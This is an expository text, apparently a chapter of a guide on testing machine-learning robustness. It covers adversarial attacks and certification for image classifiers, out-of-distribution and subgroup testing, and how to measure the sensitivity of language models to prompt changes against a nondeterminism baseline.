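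Attacks adapted to a particular model have lowered some robust accuracy figures considerably. One model on RobustBench added a component based on differential equations to an existing network. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, about 5 points higher than the original network's. When testers attacked the original network and used the resulting images on the new model, its robust accuracy fell to 64.20%, slightly below the original's. Another defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack, a black-box attack. Square Attack had already been the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on that model, which was a sign of gradient masking.

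### Current results

Nearly all the leading models use adversarial training, in which developers compute adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Bunzel (2026) collected 186 such models from RobustBench in *VanillaBench*. The collection's highest accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, at an L∞ budget of 8/255 (8 brightness units). The model that achieved it has a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

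However, that model contains an add-on called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values and so blocks part of the gradient. An attack using BPDA reduced the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%, lower than that of the same network without the add-on.

| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best-known figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
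| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | the same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The first model in the table comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard by best-known accuracy. A conventionally trained network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. On RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, an adapted attack also lowered a MeanSparse model's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%. The best ImageNet model in Croce and colleagues' list has 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy.

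Both lists omit some higher results. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy for AdvXL, a billion-parameter model trained on more than a billion images. Both robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, so adapted attacks might lower them. Neither model has an add-on like MeanSparse, so a large overestimate is less likely.

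### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with conventional training. Bunzel estimated this for each model from the published accuracy of a conventionally trained network with the same architecture or, if there was none, a closely related one.

| Test | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, all matches | Clean accuracy lost, exact matches only |
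|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The losses are larger when the robust models are compared with the best conventional model of any design, at 12.0 points for CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255 and 17.9 for ImageNet. Part of that difference comes from network design, so the matched figures are a better estimate of the loss caused by adversarial training.

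Even the matched figures are approximate. The conventional accuracies come from separate papers with different training methods. Some robust models also had extra training data, which tends to raise clean accuracy and hide part of the loss from robust training. The averages include models from as early as 2018, and newer models lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at L∞ 8/255 have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.5% for the whole group.

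### Proving that no damaging change exists

Certification proves that no change within a given radius alters the prediction, whereas an attack only searches for a change that does. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit.

One method, bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. With an L∞ budget of 4, the pixels of the two-pixel picture lie between 96 and 104 and between 56 and 64. The lowest possible stop score is then:

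3 × 96 − 4 × 64 − 25 = 7

The score stays positive, so the prediction is certified at this budget. In a neural network, the tester computes such ranges layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the true label's lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

Simple ranges do not capture how values depend on each other. Suppose two internal values both equal x₁, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −8 to 8. Such errors build up over many layers, so a failed certificate does not show that a damaging change exists. More elaborate methods track some of these dependencies but require more computation.

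Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight. RobustBench lists one such CIFAR-10 model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at L∞ 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the two, a much narrower range than an attack alone can give. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Certificates also depend on correct software, and Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

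### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a result under random noise into a worst-case guarantee. Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing the method for L2 changes. It requires no knowledge of the network's internal structure, so it works for networks too large for bound propagation.

The method builds a new model from the original one, f. For an image x, the smoothed model outputs whichever label f gives most often when x receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose f answers "stop" on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and an attacker then moves x by a change δ of L2 length r. The guarantee follows from working out how far the probability of "stop" can fall:

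1. Let A be the set of all images that f labels "stop". The tester does not know its shape and has to assume the worst one possible.
2. Let u be the distance of a noisy image from x, measured in the direction of δ. The attacker's move multiplies the probability density of that image by exp((ru − r²/2)/σ²), which grows with u.
3. The images that lose the most probability are therefore those with the smallest u. In the worst case, A consists of all images with u below some limit t.
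4. Before the attack, u has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For A to have probability p, the limit must be t = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
5. The attack raises the mean of u to r, so the probability of "stop" is now at least Φ((t − r)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
6. "Stop" remains the most frequent label as long as this probability exceeds one half, which is true whenever r is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p).

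The certified radius is therefore:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For pixel values between 0 and 1, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. An attack of length 1 could lower the probability of "stop" to 63% but could not change the smoothed model's answer.

In practice, the tester uses a lower confidence limit for p, calculated as in a random-noise test. If about 300 draws all give "stop", the limit is 0.99. With 100,000 such draws it rises to 0.99997, but R only grows to about 2.0. Raising σ increases R only if the model still classifies the noisier images reliably. If raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers p from 0.99 to 0.80, R falls from 1.16 to 0.84.

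The guarantee covers the smoothed model, not the original model f. Even with p = 0.99, f may mislabel images very close to x, or x itself, because those images can fall in the remaining 1%. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed model and run f many times for every prediction.

The guarantee is also weaker for L∞ changes, especially on large images, because small changes to every pixel add up to a large L2 norm. An L2 radius of 1.16 covers every L∞ change up to about 5/255 on a 32 by 32 pixel image, but only up to a limit below 1/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel image.

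### Are norm-bounded changes worth testing?

Critics object that small norm-bounded changes are unlike most real attacks. Patches on stop signs and slight rotations usually exceed an L∞ budget of 8/255. Talluri argues that real attackers combine changes in position, meaning and compression, which tests of a single norm miss. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions the most widely reported test, CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that training ImageNet classifiers to resist L∞ changes of 4/255 did not ensure that they classify images as people do.

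The main argument for norm-bounded tests is that a norm and a budget define the same set of changes for every tester, so results are reproducible and testers can use a new attack to correct an old score. If the budget is small enough to leave the true label intact, every successful attack reveals a clear error by the model. Croce and colleagues add that work on norm-bounded robustness has been useful in other areas, including security and interpretability. These are good reasons to use such tests to compare models and find weaknesses, but robust accuracy does not estimate how often a model will fail in use.

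Scores also depend on the norm. Wang and colleagues compared ImageNet models trained only against L∞ changes under three norms, including L1, which adds up the sizes of all the individual changes:

| Model | L∞ 4/255 | L2 2 | L1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

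The larger ConvNeXt model scores higher than the smaller one under L∞ but lower under L2 and L1. The three budgets are not equally severe, so comparing the columns does not show which norm is harder in general. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker with an L1 budget of 75 can switch 75 of the 150,528 numbers from 0 to 1, or change every number by about 0.1/255. An L∞ budget of 4/255 allows small changes everywhere but no large ones. Other models show a different pattern. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), a medium-sized vision transformer scored 47.24% under L∞, 49.02% under L2 and 29.20% under L1, at the same budgets.

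A tester who does not know which kind of change an attacker will choose can count an image as robust only if it withstands attacks under every norm. AdvXL's scores under the three norms average 62.7%, but at most 46.7% of images can withstand attacks under all three. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading models tested under several norms.

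## Testing on inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test measures how a model handles inputs from a different source than its training data, such as the road signs of another country. The inputs can differ from the training data in three ways:

| Shift | What changes | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the look of the inputs | a stop sign with unfamiliar lettering | the correct label |
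| Semantic shift | the set of classes | a camel warning sign, for which the model has no label | an abstention |
| Changed relation | the right answer for the same input | a "50" sign in miles per hour | retraining |

A system that abstains gives no prediction and leaves the decision to a driver or a cautious default. Abstaining is the only good response to a new class, because every label the model can give is wrong. A backup camera can help with a covariate shift caused by a faulty sensor, but not with a camel sign if the model has no label for it.

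A change in the relation between inputs and correct answers is harder to notice than a change in the inputs themselves. Suppose a model trained on French road signs reports speed limits in kilometres per hour. A British "50" sign looks much like a French one but means 50 miles per hour, or about 80 kilometres per hour. The photograph resembles the training images, so nothing about it would make the model abstain, and the sign alone doesn't show which unit applies. The developers have to retrain the model for Britain or give it the country as an extra input.

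The names of these shifts vary. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) call new classes "novelty" and use "semantic shift" for known objects in unusual forms, such as an overturned truck. A tester should therefore describe the change as well as name it.

The test has the following steps:

1. State the reference distribution, which is the training data that the new inputs should differ from.
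2. Collect new inputs, or build them by altering existing ones.
3. Check that they really differ from the reference.
4. Check their labels.
5. Measure accuracy for each subgroup.
6. Measure confidence and how well the system detects inputs that it should not answer.

### Why blurred images stopped being unfamiliar

Many models trained only on ImageNet's clean photographs had not seen blur or noise, so ImageNet-C could test how they handled unfamiliar images. Many newer models learn from huge collections of web images instead. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one of these collections, LAION-400M, for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar pictures. A model trained on such data may do well on ImageNet-C because it generalizes well or because it has already seen blurred and compressed images.

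Some recent studies still use the older distortions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares 31 models with people on 14 sets of images with distortions such as uniform noise and changes in contrast. Several of the models learned from web images, so some of these distortions may not be OOD for them.

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

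| Distortion | Effect | Weakest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 4 × 4 to 28 × 28 tiles |
| Glitched | shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | redraws the image as short coloured lines | 224 to 60 vertical sections |
| Geometric shapes | covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
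| Stickers | pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of squares in a grid | by 50 to 150–255 units |

Applying each distortion at five levels to 4,368 ImageNet photographs gave 131,040 images. The model chooses among 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "chair", so random guessing is right about 6% of the time.

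### Checking that the images are different

Li and colleagues used three checks to compare LAION-C with ImageNet-C. The first was the search for similar pictures in the web data. Finding a match can show that a distortion is familiar, but finding none is weaker evidence that the distortion is new, because a search can miss pictures with unhelpful captions.

The second check measured the distance between collections of images. A separate network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) then compares the means and the spread of these features in two collections. For a single feature with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is:

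FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The full version also accounts for correlations between features. The FID from the LAION web images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so LAION-C is further from the web data. No particular FID marks the point where images become OOD, and the values depend on the network that computes the features. Part of each distance may also come from the subjects of the photographs rather than the distortions. A tester can estimate that part by computing the same FID for the undistorted photographs.

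The third check compared how difficult the datasets are for models. Li and colleagues argue that if models trained on web images do much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, LAION-C is probably further from their training data. This argument risks being circular, because if testers call images unfamiliar when models fail on them, models fail on unfamiliar images by definition. The definition that Guérin and colleagues considered, in which a set of images is OOD once accuracy falls below a threshold, has the same problem.

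Images can also be difficult for other reasons, such as tiny objects, wrong labels or missing evidence. Saxena and colleagues found that even the mildest level of glass blur, one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, lowered the accuracy of the model Gemma 3 12B by 8.9 percentage points in one set of results. Difficulty is especially weak evidence that LAION-C images are unlike the training data, because its creators chose distortions that challenged models in early trials. They also set the strongest level so that either people or a particular vision model would do no better than guessing.

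*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each image a confusion score based on the class probabilities that a model assigns to it. OOD sets had higher average scores than ordinary test data, and images with higher scores had higher error rates. The paper identifies the larger share of confusing images in OOD sets as a major source of the drop in accuracy. But the score comes from models, so it is not independent evidence that the images are unfamiliar. To show that, testers need evidence that does not use the models' errors, such as where the images came from, a search of the training data or feature distances.

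Difficulty is still worth measuring, because a test is useless if the distortion removes the information needed to answer correctly. Li and colleagues checked this by further training one model on images with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so those images still contained enough information. On the strongest mosaics, it rose only from 14.7% to 47.7%. Because the model had now trained on these distortions, its new scores don't measure OOD performance.

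### Results on LAION-C

Li and colleagues compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who each classified 600 images (11,400 trials in total). The participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 classes.

| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |
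| Mosaic | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Shapes | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

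The best models beat the best people by a wide margin on the last three distortions and were close to them on vertical lines and glitched images. People were clearly ahead only on mosaics. Each participant seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2% average for the "best person" probably combines different people.

Better accuracy does not mean that the models recognize objects as people do. At the strongest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models use what remains of the background. They also measured whether models and people make mistakes on the same images:

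error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 80% of images, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The models' consistency with people was at most about 0.45, where 1 would mean that the models and people failed on exactly the same images.

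All these scores are for models from 2024 or earlier, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so they are not evidence about the leading models of 2026. More recent tests measure other things. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether models can name the distortion in an image, rather than the object. The distortions include blur, noise, compression, and changes in colour, brightness and geometry. Saxena and colleagues tested newer models, but on familiar kinds of distortion. The strongest elastic distortion lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B by 13.9 points.

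### Labels and subgroups

Wrong labels can make a model appear to generalize poorly. If 5% of the labels on a set of foreign traffic signs are wrong, a perfect model scores only 95%. Somebody who knows the country's traffic rules should check the labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which relabelled 625 ImageNet classes, found that measured accuracy depends heavily on label quality and the test procedure. Some procedures discard answers that are not on the list of classes, while others make the task too easy by offering implausible alternatives.

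With the labels checked, the tester can divide the inputs into subgroups, such as signs photographed by day and at night. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses two common summaries:

worst-group accuracy = lowest accuracy in any subgroup

adjusted accuracy = average of the subgroup accuracies, with equal weight for each

Suppose a model is right on 90% of 900 daytime signs and 50% of 100 night-time signs. Its overall accuracy is 86%, its adjusted accuracy is 70% and its worst-group accuracy is 50%. If there are many small groups, the worst group can look bad by chance. With 20 groups of 50 signs and a true accuracy of 90% in each, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 82%. The tester can check a poor result by collecting and testing more signs from that group.

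Even accuracy measured within a subgroup can hide a serious failure. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a model that was 89% accurate on a subgroup of men with a high body-mass index but detected only about 10% of the positive cases among them. The figures imply that only about 7% of the group were positive, so the model could be accurate while missing most of them. Testers should therefore report errors for each class within each subgroup.

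Several methods are meant to predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail when subgroups involve a strong spurious correlation, which is a pattern that helps to predict the label in the training data but does not hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns to call any animal on green grass a cow, because cows usually appear on pasture in its training pictures. The methods are least reliable for subgroups where such a correlation does not hold, so measuring accuracy on those subgroups still requires labelled examples.

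### Confidence and abstention

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, but a model that is calibrated on familiar inputs may not be calibrated on new ones. If the road-sign model's average confidence falls from 0.95 at home to 0.93 abroad, while its accuracy falls from 96% to 71%, it is overconfident by 22 percentage points abroad. A user who saw only the confidence would hardly notice the drop in accuracy.

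A system can also use its confidence as a simple detector of unfamiliar inputs, abstaining when confidence is below a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector rejects against the share of familiar inputs it wrongly rejects, across all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one.

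Suppose three familiar signs get confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two camel signs get 0.70 and 0.50. The familiar sign has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A detector no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

A high AUC does not guarantee that most rejections are justified. Suppose a detector rejects 90% of unfamiliar signs and 10% of familiar ones, and 100 of 10,000 signs are unfamiliar. It rejects 90 unfamiliar signs but also 990 familiar ones. The tester should therefore report both counts at the threshold the system will use.

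Rejecting every unfamiliar input isn't always desirable either. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some OOD inputs are harmless and some familiar ones cause errors, so they recommend judging a detector by how well it finds wrong predictions. When inputs belong to new classes, every prediction is wrong, so detecting unfamiliar inputs also finds the errors. Under covariate shift, the model can still be right about an unfamiliar input. For example, a detector makes the system less useful if it rejects a foreign stop sign that the model read correctly.

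An input can also combine a new class with a new appearance, such as a deer on a foggy road when the model was trained on neither deer nor fog. In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) argue that a severe change in appearance can push the features of known and unknown objects into the same region, which makes it harder both to classify known objects and to detect unknown ones. They test with the same distortions on known and unknown classes, so a detector can't score well just by recognizing fog. Their method uses inputs that probably belong to known classes to estimate how the fog changes the features, then corrects for that change in the remaining inputs.

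*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) found that detectors became much worse when the training data had stronger spurious correlations between backgrounds and labels. It also found that unknown inputs with a familiar background were hard to detect. Tests for road signs should therefore include unknown signs on familiar streets as well as pictures of unrelated things.

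### Effective robustness and accuracy on the line

A model with high accuracy on familiar data often does better on new data too, so a high OOD score may only reflect a generally better model. Taori, Dave and colleagues introduced effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) to separate robustness from general accuracy. They compared 204 models and used those trained without special robustness methods to fit a baseline β, which predicts accuracy on new data from accuracy on familiar data.

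effective robustness = accuracy on new data − β(clean accuracy)

relative robustness = accuracy on new data with a robustness method − accuracy on new data without it

The invented figures below show why both are needed. Methods A and B start from the same ordinary model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on new data | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
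| Ordinary | 90% | 60% | 60% | 0 | n/a |
| With method A | 96% | 83% | 75% | +8 | +23 |
| With method B | 80% | 50% | 42% | +8 | −10 |

Both methods have an effective robustness of 8 points, but method B makes the model worse on the new data. In 2020, only a few models had positive values on both measures, and none had large values on both.

Positive effective robustness may also come from training on data like the test set. Li and colleagues raise this possibility for CLIP, which was trained on web images and did much better than ImageNet-trained models on older OOD tests. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask a similar question about training methods designed to improve generalization, because recent methods start from models trained on web data.

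Effective robustness depends on a regular relation between clean accuracy and accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues reported a strong positive correlation between the two across many models, for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Researchers often took this to mean that harmful spurious correlations were rare in practice. In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues found the reverse relation on several real datasets, where models with higher clean accuracy do worse on new data.

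### Subgroups hidden by the average

An average can follow the expected pattern while a subgroup does the opposite. Suppose a tester photographs 800 foreign signs by day and 200 at night:

| Model | Domestic accuracy | Foreign, day | Foreign, night | All foreign signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| B | 96% | 85% | 30% | 74% |

Model B is better overall on both domestic and foreign signs, but much worse on foreign signs at night. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subgroups without deciding in advance what their inputs had in common. They trained up to 4,200 models on each dataset and recorded which OOD inputs each model classified correctly. An algorithm then selected inputs on which models with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.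 The table gives the largest subset in each dataset for which the correlation between the two accuracies was about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | OOD inputs | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon, hospital 5) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
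| Drawings and photographs (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all the OOD images and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. Patients with certain conditions around the lungs made up 68% of the subset, compared with 61% overall.

Because the algorithm searched for a negative correlation, it could have found one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore measured the correlation on models that they had not used to choose the images, and it was still negative. It was weaker but still negative when these models had different architectures. Choosing the images that models most often misclassified gave a correlation near zero, and choosing those with the most unusual features often gave a positive one. Neither difficulty nor distance from the training data alone therefore explains the failures. The subsets show that a problem exists in these collections,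 but they don't measure how common it is elsewhere.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected images ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues do not count this as evidence of robustness, because the models may have been trained on these public datasets, or both the "familiar" and the "new" images may have been new to them.

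Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues' *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that most leading OOD datasets lack the changes in spurious correlations that would expose a model's shortcuts. It recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break these correlations. For example, if a road-sign model has learned to associate "speed limit 50" signs with houses, a useful new test set would include those signs on country roads.

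### Searching for the smallest harmful shift

A fixed test set covers only the changes that somebody thought to collect. A distributional stress test instead searches for the smallest change to the data that raises the model's average loss to a chosen level r. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow two kinds of change. The search can move an input, as when noise alters a sensor reading, or change its weight, as when night-time photographs become more common. With weights w that average 1, the cost for each input is:

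cost = θ₁ × w × (distance moved)² + θ₂ × (w log w − w + 1)

The search finds the smallest average cost at which the weighted average loss reaches r. A larger minimum means a more stable model. The tester sets θ₁ and θ₂, which control how much each kind of change adds to the cost. If θ₁ is infinite, only the weights can change, and if θ₂ is infinite, only the inputs can change.

Suppose the road-sign model misclassifies 10% of test photographs, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and r is 30%. If only the weights can change, the solution with the smallest average penalty triples the weight of the misclassified photographs and multiplies the other weights by about 0.78. That penalty is 0.154 × θ₂, compared with 0.324 × θ₂ for a model with 5% errors. But every model with 10% errors gets the same result, so this version of the test adds no information beyond the error rate.

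The test provides more information when it can change the inputs as well as their weights. It then finds photographs that need only a small change to cause an error, and changes them just enough to cause one. Two models with the same error rate can get different results if one has more photographs close to the point where its prediction changes. A loss that depends on confidence can also distinguish these models, even when only the weights change. In an example with 200 points and a simple classifier, Blanchet and colleagues raised such a loss from 0.1 to 0.5 by changing only the weights, and the extra weight went mainly to a few points near the classifier's boundary.

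The resulting distribution can help a tester decide what data to collect next. Blanchet and colleagues also restrict the search to one input variable at a time to find the variable that needs the smallest change to cause the chosen loss. They applied their method to predictions of income, health insurance and COVID-19 mortality.

The smallest harmful shift may never occur in practice, so the tester still has to compare it with real records. For neural networks, the search follows gradients and can miss a smaller harmful shift, just as an adversarial attack can miss a damaging change. The search also keeps each input's original label, so it cannot produce a camel sign or any other new class, and testing for those requires new photographs.

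## Running the four tests on language models

A language model takes a text prompt and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The four tests still apply, but text has no natural norm for measuring the size of a change. Changing one brightness value in a photograph almost never changes what it shows, but changing one letter can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "Parking is now allowed" becomes "Parking is not allowed". The usual measure for text is edit distance, which counts the characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It is only 1 for these two sentences, while "At present, you may park" is many edits from the first sentence and means much the same. Limiting edit distance therefore doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same, so the tester has to check the altered prompts.

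Language model output is also harder to compare. Two correct paragraphs may have few words in common, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

### The four kinds of change in text

| Kind | Change to the prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | typing errors drawn by chance | each letter has a 2% chance of disappearing |
| Systematic | one fixed rule for every prompt | the answer options appear in reverse order |
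| Adversarial | text found by a search for errors | the tester keeps a rewording because it caused a wrong answer |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | new prompts unlike the training data | questions in a dialect absent from training |

A paraphrase can be any of the first three kinds of change. It is random if the tester draws it at random, systematic if the tester puts the same new instruction in front of every question, and adversarial if the tester picks the most damaging of 50 paraphrases.

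When the tester reverses the order of the options, the correct answer moves from A to D, so a model that still answers "A" has chosen a different option. Questions about beliefs have no correct option, so a tester can measure only whether the answer stays the same. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares these questions with factual multiple-choice questions.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

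Language models usually pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens, and at temperature 0 they always take the most likely one. Answers can vary even then. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main reason is that a server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using it. The batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and rounding makes the order matter:

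(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice. In the lab's test with a Qwen3 model, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, which shared their first 102 tokens, according to the summary in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*.

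Some models do not let the tester fix the temperature. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects the setting on Amazon's Bedrock service. DeepSeek's R1 accepts the setting but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that R1, when sent the same question twice, gave the same correct answer both times but with different derivations.

Testers who run a model on their own computers can make its output repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that does this with an average slowdown of about 34%. The software removes variation between identical runs but does not make the model less sensitive to input changes. A typing error can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks and lead to a completely different answer, even though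 the baseline variation between identical runs is 0%.

### Measuring the excess over a baseline

The test has six steps:

1. Run the unchanged prompts repeatedly, at the settings of the real system, and record how often two runs disagree.
2. Generate variants by a stated rule.
3. Check that each variant keeps the meaning and the correct answer.
4. Run each variant as often as the unchanged prompt and over the same period, because a provider may update the model in between.
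5. Compare the answers by meaning, using the same method throughout.
6. Report both disagreement rates and the difference between them.

Suppose two runs of the unchanged prompt disagree on 4% of 1,000 questions, and runs of the unchanged prompt and its paraphrase disagree on 9%. The paraphrase would then account for about 5 percentage points of the disagreement. The sampling error on that difference is about 2 points either way, so the difference is probably real. With 100 questions, the sampling error would be about 7 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

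The 5 points could have two causes. The paraphrase may have changed the model's usual answer on about 5% of the questions, or it may have left every usual answer unchanged but made the model deviate from it more often. If each question has two possible answers and all questions are equally unstable, two runs on the same paraphrase would disagree about 4% of the time in the first case and 14% in the second. A tester who runs each paraphrase only once cannot tell these cases apart.

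Comparing unequal numbers of runs can create an apparent effect where none exists. If a model departs from its usual answer on 2% of runs, two runs disagree about 4% of the time, but 11 runs include at least one disagreement about 20% of the time. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that the share of questions with one consistent answer fell with each added paraphrase, and concluded that paraphrasing confuses models. If a model's answers vary between runs, repeating the unchanged question would also lower that share, so the fall alone does not show how much the wording contributed.

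*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends publishing at least the exact prompt template, the decoding settings (such as temperature), the rule for ordering items, the number of prompt variants and the method of combining their results.

### Checking that the meaning is unchanged

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to reach it. They checked the four changes most likely to break this rule: typing errors, deleted common words, merged words and split words. A language model judged 2,400 altered questions and found five failures. In a smaller sample, its verdicts agreed with those of three expert annotators 94% of the time. The failures involved words essential to the logic of a question. For example, splitting "greater than" can change a comparison, and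 deleting "of" or "to" can make a relation between quantities ambiguous.

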